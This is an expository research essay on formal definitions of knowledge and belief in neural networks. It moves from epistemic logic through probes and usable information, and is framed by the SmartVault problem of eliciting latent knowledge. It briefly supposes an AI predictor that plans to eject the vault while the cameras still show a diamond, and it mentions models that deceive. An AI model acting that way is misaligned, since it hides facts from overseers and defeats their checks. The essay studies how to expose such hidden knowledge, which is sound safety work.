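Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether models could search their stored facts in reverse, going from the facts to the person. Accuracy was near zero whatever the prompt, even when the models had stored the facts perfectly, and GPT-4 showed the same weakness. Here again the weights contain the information, but the states computed for a particular question apparently do not make it available.

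These experiments come close to the repair but don't quite carry it out, because they compare many people whose facts were drawn separately instead of redrawing the facts about the same people and training again. A closer test would train many models on the same names with different employers and compare their hidden states just after a name. Training an altered fact into a finished model would vary the employer with less compute. In either case, exact comparison is too sensitive. Two models that start from different random weights will have different hidden states for reasons unrelated to the employer, so the experimenter would almost never find the matching states needed for a refutation.

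### Why mathematical facts resist the repair

Christiano's 2019 post describes a program C that outputs 1 when given the number 113327. If C would have output 0 had 113327 been composite (a product of smaller whole numbers), one might conclude that C "knows" that 113327 is prime. This resembles the reasoning about Paris, except that 113327 is not composite in any possible run. *Towards formalizing universality* says that the example involves "logical counterfactuals", suppositions about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false, and leaves open whether anyone can make the example precise.

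Varying the training data does not help. Even in a run where the network was trained on texts that say 113327 is composite, the number would still be prime, so the run could not serve as a counterexample. Since 113327 is prime at every point, both the network and the stone K-know that it is prime, regardless of how the network was trained.

Part of the idea still works if the proposition is "the number given to C is prime" and the local state is only C's output. The set of runs can then include many numbers, some prime and some composite. An output of 1 K-knows that the number is prime if C outputs 1 only for primes. If the local state included the number itself, this K-knowledge would be automatic.

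The verdict still depends on which numbers are in the run set. For example, C might output 1 whenever dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by its input n leaves a remainder of 1. This test accepts every odd prime, including 113327, but it also accepts 341 (11 × 31). If the run set includes 341, an output of 1 never K-knows that n is prime, even when n is 113327. If the run set excludes 341 and every other composite number that passes the test, an output of 1 always K-knows that n is prime.

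Testing C on other numbers can show whether its answers track primality in general, but it can't supply the missing situation in which 113327 itself is composite. The difficulty is greater for a single statement such as "there are infinitely many twin primes" (pairs of primes that differ by two), because it has no obvious family of similar cases, some true and some false, to use in place of different inputs.

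### What verification of neural agents has proved

Researchers in formal verification have built interpreted systems that contain neural networks, and they make both choices explicitly. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) give each agent a local state consisting of a private state and a percept that a neural network computes from the agent's surroundings. The network's hidden layers are not part of the local state.

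The approach was tested on two aircraft with automatic collision-avoidance systems. Each pilot's local state consists of the aircraft's climb rate and the latest advice from its system. In the starting situations, the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically, one climbing and the other descending, and are 25 seconds from being dangerously close horizontally. One property to check was whether a pilot has a strategy that leaves the aircraft safely separated after a given number of steps.

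The method relies on the networks being piecewise linear, which means they follow a linear formula within each of many regions of their input. A program can then translate the system into linear inequalities, some with variables restricted to whole numbers, and search for a starting situation that violates the property. If the inequalities have no solution, the property holds for every starting situation, even if there are infinitely many, which testing examples could not guarantee.

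Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, proved that such guarantees have limits. If a property has no time limit, such as "the agent eventually reaches its goal", no algorithm can decide it for every system of this kind. The proof encodes a general-purpose computer in the system, storing its memory tape in the digits of two real numbers, so deciding the property would solve the halting problem. The problem is decidable for a fixed number of steps, but still takes a great deal of computation in the worst case.

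*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extended the approach to agents whose networks carry a hidden state from one step to the next. The method can determine whether some properties with no time limit hold, though no method could do this for all such properties.

These three specification languages can express that a condition holds after some number of steps, or that a group of agents can bring it about, but none has an operator for "agent i knows p". The interpreted-systems framework allows statements about knowledge to be checked automatically. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* does this with a program called MCK, for agents whose protocols people have written as code. Kouvaros, in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2023), reports the same division in one research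 group's methods, which covered knowledge for conventionally programmed agents but only time-limited temporal and strategic properties for neural ones. Temporal logic also dominates the specifications used for agents built on language models, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026).

Hosseini and colleagues remark that it would be easy to let their specifications refer to agents' hidden states. That alone would not let the specifications express what an agent knows, because knowledge also depends on every other point with the same hidden state.

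For piecewise linear networks, the same kind of search could in principle test a claim of K-knowledge. The inequalities would describe two copies of the system in the same local state, with the proposition true in one and false in the other. A solution would be a counterexample. If there were no solution, the agent would K-know the proposition whenever it was true. The proposition would also have to be expressible as inequalities, which is easy for "the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other" but not for "the diamond is in the room". Size is another obstacle. The collision-avoidance networks had seven hidden layers of 45 units each, and Kouvaros names scale as the main remaining challenge even for properties that do not involve knowledge.

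## Limiting knowledge to what can be computed from the state

K-knowledge only requires the local state to determine a fact, however hard the fact is to compute from that state. A language model's hidden states determine almost everything about its prompt, so even a perfect test of K-knowledge would often give an unhelpful result.

Suppose a prompt contains a 600-digit number n, the product of two large primes. No published method can recover the primes from n in a practical amount of time, but a hidden state that determines n still K-knows them. Fischer and Zuck (1987) used factoring to make this objection in *Relative Knowledge and Belief*. If someone discovers a fast way to factor, the argument can use another hard computation instead.

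Under the possible-worlds definition, an agent knows every consequence of what it knows, a defect logicians call logical omniscience. The defect is harmless in proofs that no protocol can do some task. But people who say that a network knows more than its outputs show usually mean information that the network, or someone reading its states, could access. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* describes the definition as suited only to "ideal knowers".

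### Different prompts give different hidden states

A network might escape the objection if it discarded part of the prompt along the way. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that it almost never does. Their theorem concerns the last hidden state at the last position, in language models where each position draws only on itself and earlier ones. It has these conditions:

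- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component of the network is a smooth function of a kind called real-analytic, which includes common choices such as GELU.
- The starting weights come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, the probability that any two different prompts share a hidden state is zero.

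The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. This one is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts, for instance by making the last position attend to the first token where they differ. Randomly drawn weights therefore give the two prompts different hidden states with probability one. This remains true after training, because a gradient step cannot map a region of weights that has volume onto a set that has none. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them at once.

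Someone could still cause a collision deliberately by giving two vocabulary words the same vector. The theorem also treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, or about 131,000 bits at 32 bits each, and each prompt token can carry about 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 7,800 tokens than possible hidden states, so some of these prompts must collide, though nobody knows which ones and people may never type them.

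Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, code and other sources and compared the last hidden states of about 5 billion pairs. No pair came within a millionth of a unit, their threshold for a collision. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results, by their count more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again they found no collisions. Storing the weights at low precision breaks the theorem's conditions, but this also produced no collisions in their tests.

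Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the prompt from the hidden states of one layer at every position. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first hidden state, then does the same for each later token in turn. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The theorem implies that the last position's state alone also determines the prompt, but they left an efficient way of recovering it from that state to future work.

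Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search to recover ten-token prompts, again from GPT-2's states at every position. With their standard settings, the search recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly. A longer search that considered more candidate tokens recovered 97.5%, and SIPIT recovered all of the prompts they used to compare the two methods. Most of the errors were common function words, whose vectors lie close to those of many other tokens. The states still contained the information when recovery failed, so the failures were due to the search.

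K-knowledge is therefore nearly automatic for any fact the prompt determines, such as how many letters it contains or what the factors of n are. For facts about the outside world, such as whether the SmartVault's diamond is gone, K-knowledge still depends on the run set.

### Treating nearby states as equal

Later layers may produce almost the same output from two hidden states that are only 0.001 apart. One simple fix is to treat two points as indistinguishable whenever their hidden states are within some distance ε of each other.

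The analyst then has to choose ε. A value of 0.01 would merge at least one pair of the tested prompts after Llama's first layer but none after its last. Distance is also a poor measure of how much a difference affects the network's later computation, because a later layer can amplify a tiny difference in one direction and remove a large one in another.

The laws of S5 also fail, because an agent can K-know p without K-knowing that it does. Suppose a state is a single number, ε is 1, and three states are possible, 0, 0.6 and 1.2. Let p be true at 0 and 0.6 and false at 1.2. At 0, the agent K-knows p, since p holds at both states within ε of 0. At 0.6 it does not, because 1.2 is also within ε. Since 0.6 is within ε of 0, the agent at 0 does not K-know that it K-knows p. Sorting the states into fixed boxes would restore the laws, but two almost identical states on either side of an edge would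 then count as different.

None of this solves the factoring problem. A model that can copy n back from its prompt plainly knows n's digits. But if n is the same at every point within ε, so are its factors, and if ε is large enough that the model no longer K-knows the factors, it no longer K-knows the digits either. Any repair that changes only which points are indistinguishable will fail in this way, because whatever follows from facts that are true at all of those points is also true at all of them. The agent therefore still K-knows every consequence of what it K-knows.

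### Computer cases, rocks and recordings

Mutual information is another way to measure what a state carries. Roughly, it is how many fewer yes-or-no questions you need, on average, to determine one thing after seeing another. For example, a computer in a shipping container might use a camera to find an object and record its location. Over many repetitions with the object in different places, the computer's memory will have high mutual information with the object's location, whatever format the computer records it in.

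But light from the object also strikes the metal case around the computer, and each photon may leave a microscopic trace there. Measured finely enough, the case could have as much mutual information with the location as the memory has. A rock has perfect mutual information with itself. A raw video recording of the container has at least as much information about the location as anything a computer derives from it, because processing cannot add information. High mutual information seems necessary for knowledge, but it does not guarantee that the information is accessible or useful to anything.

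The computer case is a less clear example than it seems, because the traces on it also depend on everything else that struck it. Without knowing those other influences, one could infer little from the traces. A one-time pad, which scrambles a message with a random key as long as the message, is an extreme example. The scrambled text alone has no mutual information with the message, so the measure gives the right result here. In public-key encryption, however, the encrypted text and the published key together determine the message, and only the amount of computation needed to recover it keeps it secret. Likewise, a network that reads n has enough information to determine its factors, and only the amount of computation needed keeps it from finding them.

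One could accept these examples and start from a basic definition, on the grounds that saying a rock knows something in a very thin sense does no harm if richer notions can be built on top. For example, information could be called accessible relative to a goal if having it makes the object better at achieving that goal. The location in the computer's memory could then count as accessible while the traces in its case did not. But this requires an account of goals, and a trained network's goals are no easier to identify than its knowledge. Limiting the computation also builds on a thin definition, but does not require an account of goals.

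### Knowledge as the output of an algorithm

The logic of awareness, an early remedy for logical omniscience, counts a fact as explicit knowledge only if the agent K-knows it and is also aware of it, meaning able to entertain it. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, show the weakness of this definition with a student who cannot solve a geometry problem because she does not have a necessary theorem in mind. The question asks whether the angle is 30 degrees, so she is aware of that proposition, and by the definition she explicitly knows the answer. A prompt that asks for the factors of n would likewise make the network aware of them. Kubono and Tojo fix the student's case by also requiring awareness of the intermediate steps. They set aside limits on search, such as when a chess player knows the rules but misses a checkmate,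 and factoring is a problem of that kind.

In 1994, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, put the computation itself into the definition. They divide an agent's local state into data ℓ and an algorithm A. The algorithm takes a proposition and the data, and answers "Yes" (the agent knows it), "No" (the agent does not know it) or "?" (the agent cannot work out whether it knows). Then:

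> Agent i algorithmically knows p at a point if and only if A(p, ℓ) = "Yes", where A and ℓ are the agent's algorithm and data at that point.

This defines a kind of belief, since A may give wrong answers. If A is sound, it answers "Yes" only when the agent K-knows p and "No" only when the agent does not, so algorithmic knowledge implies K-knowledge and truth. The agent no longer automatically knows the consequences of what it knows. For example, a sound algorithm could answer "Yes" when asked whether the prompt contains n and "?" to every question about the factors of n.

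The algorithm has to belong to the agent. For example, either a program that always answers "Yes" or one that always answers "No" is right about the claim that the smaller prime factor of n ends in 3. An agent can run both programs, but it still does not know the answer, because it cannot tell which program to trust. Halpern and colleagues avoid this problem by making the algorithm an agent uses part of the agent's local state.

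They also apply the definition to cryptography. Two agents receive the same encrypted message, but only one has the secret key, such as the factorisation of a large number. Both K-know what the message says, but only the agent with the key algorithmically knows it. Halpern and colleagues note that the key could count as either data or part of the algorithm, depending on the application.

In a trained network, the natural choice for A is the later layers, which turn a hidden state into an answer. A model that cannot output the factors of n then does not know them. But this choice also rules out latent knowledge, because the network knows only what it would answer. The model that Villuri and colleagues tested answered YES to valid and invalid conclusions alike, so its own algorithm is unsound and gives it no knowledge of which conclusions are valid. The classifier they trained on its hidden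 states did much better, but that classifier was not part of the network. An account of latent knowledge therefore has to allow some algorithms from outside the network and specify which ones.

Fischer and Zuck define knowledge relative to a chosen machine M, which need not be part of the agent. M must run efficiently and read only the agent's local state. In every possible state of the system, it must output either a correct value or "?". The agent knows the value relative to M whenever M outputs one.

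This allows for knowledge that an agent has by luck. Suppose M divides n by every other number in the prompt. If an earlier sentence happens to contain one of the factors, M will find it, and the network knows the factors of n relative to M. If n is the only number in the prompt, M outputs "?". So a network can know the factors of one number without a general method of factoring.

"Efficiently" means that M's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. This suits cryptography, where someone can always choose a longer number. But a given network accepts only finitely many prompts, so an enormous table could in principle list the answer for each. Lookup time would have a fixed maximum, so the table would count as efficient and the condition would exclude nothing. A definition for one particular network therefore needs a specific limit on the resources M can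 use.

### Extracting knowledge from a prover

Cryptographers needed a definition of knowledge for zero-knowledge proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier of something without giving the verifier anything else of use. K-knowledge cannot capture this condition. If Alice sends Bob the factors of a number they can both see, he gains no K-knowledge of them, but he can now do computations that he could not feasibly do before.

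Yoram Moses proposed counting a fact as known only if an efficient algorithm can decide, from the agent's local state, whether the agent K-knows it. Bob always K-knows the factors but cannot always compute them, so by this standard he does not know them. Halpern, Moses and Tuttle extended the approach in 1988 to include probability. They used a notion called practical knowledge to define interactive proofs but left open how to characterise zero knowledge in such terms, according to *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge* (Halpern, Pass and Raman, 2009), which supplies a formula that does so. Fischer and Zuck thought Moses's original requirement too strict because the algorithm must give the right verdict in every case, so someone who happens to have the factors of one number does not count as knowing them.

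Another approach is to test whether one can get the fact out of the machine. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) discusses a protocol involving two graphs, G₁ and G₂, each a set of dots joined by lines. The graphs are identical except for the labels on the dots, and the prover wants to show a verifier that it knows a relabelling that turns one into the other. The prover scrambles the labels of G₁ to make a third graph, H, and sends H to the verifier. The verifier picks G₁ or G₂ at random and asks how to relabel it to get H. A prover that knows how the original graphs match can always answer. Without that knowledge, a prover can prepare for only one of the two questions, so it passes half the time.

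Now suppose someone can rerun the prover from the moment it sent H. They can ask both questions and combine the answers into a relabelling between G₁ and G₂. A program that does this is called a knowledge extractor. Let p(x) be the probability that the prover convinces the verifier on input x, and let κ(x) be the knowledge error, which is roughly the chance of passing without knowing. Bellare and Goldreich call the protocol a proof of knowledge if a single extractor works for every prover with p(x) > κ(x). It must output a correct answer within an expected number of steps of at most

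> |x|ᶜ / (p(x) − κ(x)),

where |x| is the length of the input and c is a constant. In the graph protocol, κ is 1/2. A prover that passes 75% of the time allows the extractor 4|x|ᶜ steps, while one that passes 51% of the time allows 100|x|ᶜ, because a prover that barely beats guessing provides weaker evidence.

The definition limits the computation used to extract the answer from the prover, but not the prover's own computation. A machine that spent a trillion years factoring n by brute force would know the factors under this definition, because it could pass the test and an extractor could recover them. A language model with only n in its prompt would presumably fail the test, so the definition would give no grounds for saying that it knows the factors.

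Anyone with a neural network's weights can rerun the network from the same state as often as they like, which suits this approach. But the method also needs a test that reliably separates those who have the answer from those who don't. Such a test is easy to make for factors, because anyone can check a proposed factor by dividing. The SmartVault's owner has no comparable way to check whether the diamond is gone, which is why they wanted a reporter.

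### L-knowledge

Work on the SmartVault problem has led to a definition of knowledge that sets an explicit limit on computation. It comes from a scheme with three levels of knowledge, which differ in how much they require of the predictor.

The least demanding level counts as knowledge everything that one could infer from the predictor's activity, so it again assumes logical omniscience, here extended to probabilistic inference. If the predictor represents how a row of dominoes is standing, a reporter must be able to say how they will fall, even if working that out takes a detailed simulation.

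At the next level, a system knows a fact if a computationally close version of that system could report it. The highest level also requires the system to know that it knows the fact. For example, someone might believe that water is made of tiny demons but make predictions that all agree with chemistry. A close version of this person could answer questions like a chemist, but the person does not know this and so does not reach the highest level. Deliberate deception may require the highest level, since a deceiver has to realise that it could tell the truth. This level has no formal definition yet.

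L-knowledge is a provisional formal version of the middle level. A program reads the complete record of the predictor's computation in some situation. It first outputs whether it can decide if X is true there, and if so, it outputs whether X is true. The definition is then:

The predictor L-knows whether X is true in a situation if some program of length K and running time T, with K + log T < L, answers the question in that situation and is correct in every situation where it gives an answer.

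The program may decline to answer, so the predictor can know whether X is true in some situations without knowing it in all of them. The program must never be wrong, which rules out the two programs that always give the same answer.

Factoring n by trying every possible divisor could take about 10³⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could finish. But K + log T grows by only one bit each time the running time doubles, and 10³⁰⁰ is about 2⁹⁹⁷. If the program needs 2,000 bits to find n in the record and carry out the division, the total is about 3,000 bits. A linear classifier that reads a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights, which take up about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each. A limit high enough to allow that classifier, written out in full, therefore also allows brute-force factoring, so the network L-knows the factors of n after all. Separate limits on length and running time would avoid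 this.

Another worry is that someone could tailor the program to a single situation. Suppose the smaller factor of n ends in 3. A program could check whether the record contains n, answer "true" if it does, and give no answer otherwise. It would never be wrong, even though it would do no factoring. Storing a 600-digit number takes about 2,000 bits, so once L is somewhat larger than that, the network L-knows that the factor ends in 3. If the run set contained only 1,000 test prompts, about ten bits beyond the program's basic code could be enough to single out one of them.

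Bellare and Goldreich require one extractor to work for all provers for a similar reason. An extractor made for a single prover could have the answer built in. For L-knowledge, one could require the program to answer in a large share of the possible situations. One could also test it on situations not used to choose it.

For safety purposes, a definition that counts too much as knowledge may be acceptable. A reporter that revealed all L-knowledge would sometimes reveal facts the predictor did not know, which would do little harm. But this works only if everything the predictor knows is also L-knowledge, and nobody has shown that. The definition excludes information that a program can compute correctly only 95% of the time, although a predictor might well rely on information of that quality. Even when a suitable program exists, finding it may take far more computation than running it.

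Planning-knowledge is one attempt to close the gap. An AI system has planning-knowledge of X if it can make plans that rely on X in an important way, so that it would act differently if X were different. This is close to ARC's informal standard, by which a model knows X only if it behaves differently depending on X in order to perform better. The conjecture, still unproved, is that planning-knowledge always implies L-knowledge for some fairly low L. If so, a reporter that revealed all such L-knowledge would expose the facts behind a plan to eject the vault into space while the cameras still showed a diamond. The conjecture would not cover a system that understands a burglar's trick but makes no plan involving it because the trick does not affect its reward. L-knowledge could still apply there, as a measure of what the system could have taken into account.

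### Probes and usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the single best program with a chosen class of predictors, V. Each predictor assigns probabilities to the possible values of a fact Y. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average error, measured in bits, that a predictor in V can achieve when it reads the state X. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest that one can achieve without reading X. The usable information is the difference:

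> I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, the usable information equals mutual information. For example, large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so the best prediction without looking at n is a 25% chance that its smaller factor ends in 3. The average error is then about 0.81 bits. An unlimited predictor can eliminate this error by factoring n. If V contains only fast programs, the usable information is probably close to zero, because there is no known fast way to improve on the 25% estimate. Tailoring a program to one number hardly helps, since the average covers all the numbers that could appear.

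Probing is the special case in which V contains only small classifiers, usually linear ones. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the results, and gives one answer if the total is above a cutoff and the other if it is below. A probe can also serve as Fischer and Zuck's machine M or as the program in the definition of L-knowledge, provided it never gives a wrong answer, which is rarely true of trained probes.

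The three-bit network shows how much the choice of readers matters. It counts the ones in its input and then outputs "odd" or "even". The table shows how many of the eight inputs the best linear classifier gets right.

| State that the classifier reads | Parity | First bit |
|---|---|---|
| The three bits | 6 | 8 |
| The count | 6 | 6 |
| The odd-or-even output | 8 | 4 |

All three states K-know the parity on every input, but a linear classifier can read it without error only from the output. Usable information can therefore grow from one layer to the next, although K-knowledge cannot. Usable information about the first bit decreases instead, because the network discards information about that bit at each step.

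A slightly more powerful reader, with a cutoff on either side of each count, could always get the parity from the count. Whether the network knows the parity at that stage therefore depends on whether we allow such readers. A reader that is too powerful may work out the answer itself, as a factoring program would if given n, while one that is too weak may miss information that the network's later layers can read.

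Those later layers suggest a natural limit on a reader's computation. If a reader needs much more computation than those layers can perform, the network could not have used the same method before choosing its next word. The limit depends on how the model is used. A model that writes out its reasoning runs its layers again for each new word, so it can do more computation before it answers and can use more of the information in its hidden states.

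## Allowing for mistakes and degrees of confidence

Suppose the SmartVault's camera shows an undisturbed diamond, and a million possible runs fit that footage. The diamond is there in all but one, where a thief has replaced it with a perfect fake. If the predictor is in the same state in all million runs, it never K-knows that the diamond is there. The definition treats it the same as a predictor whose state carries no information about the diamond. K-knowledge also can't be false, so the definition can't describe a network that is wrong about a fact.

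One standard repair is to require only that the proposition be probable given the agent's state, and the other is to ignore far-fetched runs.

### Belief as high probability

To apply the probabilistic repair, the analyst puts a probability distribution on the run set. The game theorists Monderer and Samet defined belief this way in 1989, and Halpern and Tuttle worked out a version for distributed systems in 1993. For a threshold t:

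> Agent i believes p at a point if and only if the probability of p, given agent i's local state at that point, is at least t.

If the million runs are equally likely, the predictor believes that the diamond is there at any threshold up to 0.999999.

The three-bit network's state is the number of ones in its input. If all eight inputs are equally likely and the state is two, the first bit is 1 with probability 2/3, because it is 1 in two of the three possible inputs (011, 101 and 110).

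| Count | Probability that the first bit is 1 | Belief at a threshold of 0.6 | Belief at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | it is 0 | it is 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | it is 0 | none |
| 2 | 2/3 | it is 1 | none |
| 3 | 1 | it is 1 | it is 1 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the network has a belief about the first bit on all eight inputs, and the belief is true on all except 100 and 011. No method of guessing from the count can do better, because the believed value is already the likelier one for every count. At 0.9, the network has a belief only on 000 and 111, where it also K-knows the first bit.

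By construction, beliefs at threshold t are true at least a fraction t of the time, but only under the distribution the analyst chose. If 011 turned up half the time and the other seven inputs shared the rest equally, the probability of a 1 given a count of two would be only 2/9, and the network would believe the opposite at a threshold of 0.6. Nobody knows the distribution of prompts that people will type, especially people trying to make a model fail. Halpern and Tuttle separate what happens by chance from what an adversary chooses, and use a different distribution for each strategy the adversary might follow. Anyone who claims that a network believes something then has to state which strategies the claim covers.

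The repair also breaks one of the laws of K-knowledge. At a count of two, each of the three bits is 1 with probability 2/3, so at a threshold of 0.6 the network believes of each bit that it is 1. It also K-knows that one of them is 0. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, after a lottery in which each ticket will probably lose although one must win. Raising the threshold doesn't remove the paradox, because the same thing happens at a threshold of 0.99 with 100 bits and a count of 99.

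### Belief as truth in the most plausible runs

In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, Friedman and Halpern replace probability with plausibility, which only has to put sets of situations in some order and need not be a number. Each set must be at least as plausible as any of its subsets. An agent believes p if it K-knows that p is more plausible than not-p. Often, but not always, this means that p is true in all the most plausible situations compatible with the agent's state. In a similar, earlier proposal by Moses and Shoham, an agent believes whatever it would K-know given some assumption, such as that nobody has touched the camera.

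One way to represent plausibility is to rank runs by how surprising they are, with ordinary runs at rank 0 and more surprising runs at higher ranks. Suppose the runs in which nobody enters the vault have rank 0 and the run with the perfect fake has rank 2. A predictor whose state fits both believes that the diamond is there, and this belief is false if the run with the fake is the actual one. If later footage rules out every run of rank 0, the predictor believes whatever is true in all the least surprising runs that remain.

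Friedman and Halpern show that, under two natural assumptions, belief obeys a set of laws called KD45. KD45 differs from S5 only in replacing the law that whatever an agent knows is true with the weaker law that an agent never believes a contradiction.

The lottery paradox does not arise with a ranking, because an agent's beliefs are all true in the same most plausible runs. If 110 ranks as the most plausible input, then when the count is two, the three-bit network believes that the first two bits are 1 and the third is 0. If the input is actually 011, two of these beliefs are false, but all three are still consistent with each other. If all inputs rank equally, the network believes only what it K-knows.

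So much depends on where the plausibility ranking comes from. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* adds a plausibility assignment to the runs and truth rule of an interpreted system and calls the result a plausibility system. Friedman and Halpern treat plausibility as the agent's own subjective estimate, but a trained network does not come with an estimate that anyone can look up. An analyst who supplies the ranking can excuse almost any error by calling the actual run far-fetched. The analyst should at least settle on the ranking before looking at the network's mistakes.

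### A false belief or a missing fact

When the three-bit network is given 011 again, it holds the number of 1s, which is two. Given that count, the first bit is 2/3 likely to be 1. One could say that the network falsely believes the first bit is 1, or equally that it has no view about that bit and 2/3 measures how little can be inferred from the count.

Another network has a unit that is meant to copy the first bit but stores the wrong value a third of the time. If 0 and 1 are equally common, the probability that the first bit is 1 when this unit holds a 1 is 2/3, the same as when the first network's count is two. But if the bit is actually 0, this unit has made a mistake, whereas a count of two on input 011 is correct. Probability alone therefore can't distinguish a false belief from missing information.

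The philosopher Fred Dretske's influential account of information faced this problem. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes it, a state carries the information that p exactly when it makes p certain (a probability of 1), under suitable background conditions. This is close to K-knowledge and excludes error for the same reason. Dretske made room for misrepresentation by adding a learning period. A state represents p if it carried the information that p at the end of that period, so it can occur later, and still represent p, when p is false.

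Training gives a network a well-defined learning period, but Dretske's answer still leaves open what a state represents. Budding's horse classifier relied on watermarks. If it is shown a cow with a watermark, its "horse" state either misrepresents the cow as a horse or correctly represents the watermark. Both readings fit everything that happened in training. Also, few networks reach a probability of 1 by the end of training.

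Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, look instead at what a state is supposed to do. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is a head chef. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to help it predict text. If a false picture of the world did this better than a true one, nothing would have gone wrong, so Hofweber and colleagues argue that such states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. They think that fine-tuning (further training) that rewards truthful answers could turn them into beliefs. This account does distinguish the faulty copying unit from the count. But it seems to imply that two models with identical weights could differ in whether they have beliefs, if only one got its weights through training for truthfulness, and that inspecting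 the weights could not show whether either model has beliefs.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein start from what would make it useful to describe a model as having beliefs. They propose four conditions for an internal representation, taken together with a way of decoding it: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more belief-like it is.

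Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. It is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Probabilistic belief meets this requirement almost too easily, since a high threshold guarantees a high rate of truth for any state, even a printout of the prompt. Belief based on plausibility guarantees this only if the far-fetched runs are also rare. Accuracy on a limited set of statements can also mislead. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had picked up something that merely coincided with truth.

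Coherence requires decoded beliefs to be roughly consistent, to extend to logical combinations of statements, and to survive rewording. Conditional probabilities always obey the laws of probability, but that coherence comes from the analyst's arithmetic rather than from the network. Beliefs defined by a threshold can still clash, as they do at a count of two. Rewording is a harder test, because "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same fact but put the network in different states. Neither repair ensures that the two states support the same belief. Coherence is also not enough on its own, since "most Westerners believe this" can be about as consistent across statements as "this is true".

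Neither repair requires uniformity, meaning that one decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without uniformity, nobody could use a decoder to find out what a model believes on a topic where the answer is unknown. The existing evidence weighs mildly against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction separating the hidden states of true statements from those of false ones differed between plain and negated statements about cities. One could add uniformity to either repair by requiring a single program, within the computational limits already discussed, to decode beliefs on many subjects.

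The last condition, use, is that the model draws on the representation to compute its output. Neither K-knowledge nor the repaired definitions require this. Interventions can test for it, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that it is hard to predict how intervening on a belief should change the output. True beliefs would help both a model trying to tell the truth and a model trying to deceive, but the two would behave quite differently.

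### Hidden states that track probabilities

The three-bit network holds the number two but not the number 2/3. Other networks do seem to hold the probabilities themselves in their hidden states. The evidence comes from networks trained on sequences whose source also has a hidden state.

Imagine a source that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, over and over. An observer who tunes in and sees a 0 should think it 2/3 likely to be the fixed 0, because the random bit comes out as 0 only half the time. If another 0 follows, the first must have been the random bit, since a 1 always follows the fixed 0. In general, let η be the row of probabilities the observer gives to the source's hidden states, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of chances that the source, starting in one state, emits symbol x and moves to another. After seeing x, the observer's new probabilities are

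> η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that dividing makes the new probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing one's probabilities in the light of evidence.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol from such sources. One source had three hidden states, so the ideal observer's probabilities for them can be plotted as points in a triangle, where they form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the network's internal states, each made up of 64 numbers, to these probabilities, and the map reproduced the fractal. It also did so on held-out inputs when fitted on only 20% of the data. When they shuffled which probabilities went with which input, the map sent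 every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not just an artifact of the fitting procedure.

Another source emitted two random bits, then a 1 if they differed and a 0 if they matched. Different beliefs about this source often call for the same prediction of the next symbol, so a network could seemingly predict well without distinguishing them. The transformer still distinguished them. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not distances between the next-symbol predictions (0.31). Shai and colleagues found this pattern only when they read all the layers together, not in any single layer. They did not test whether the network used these representations to update its beliefs, and none of their sources had more than five hidden states.

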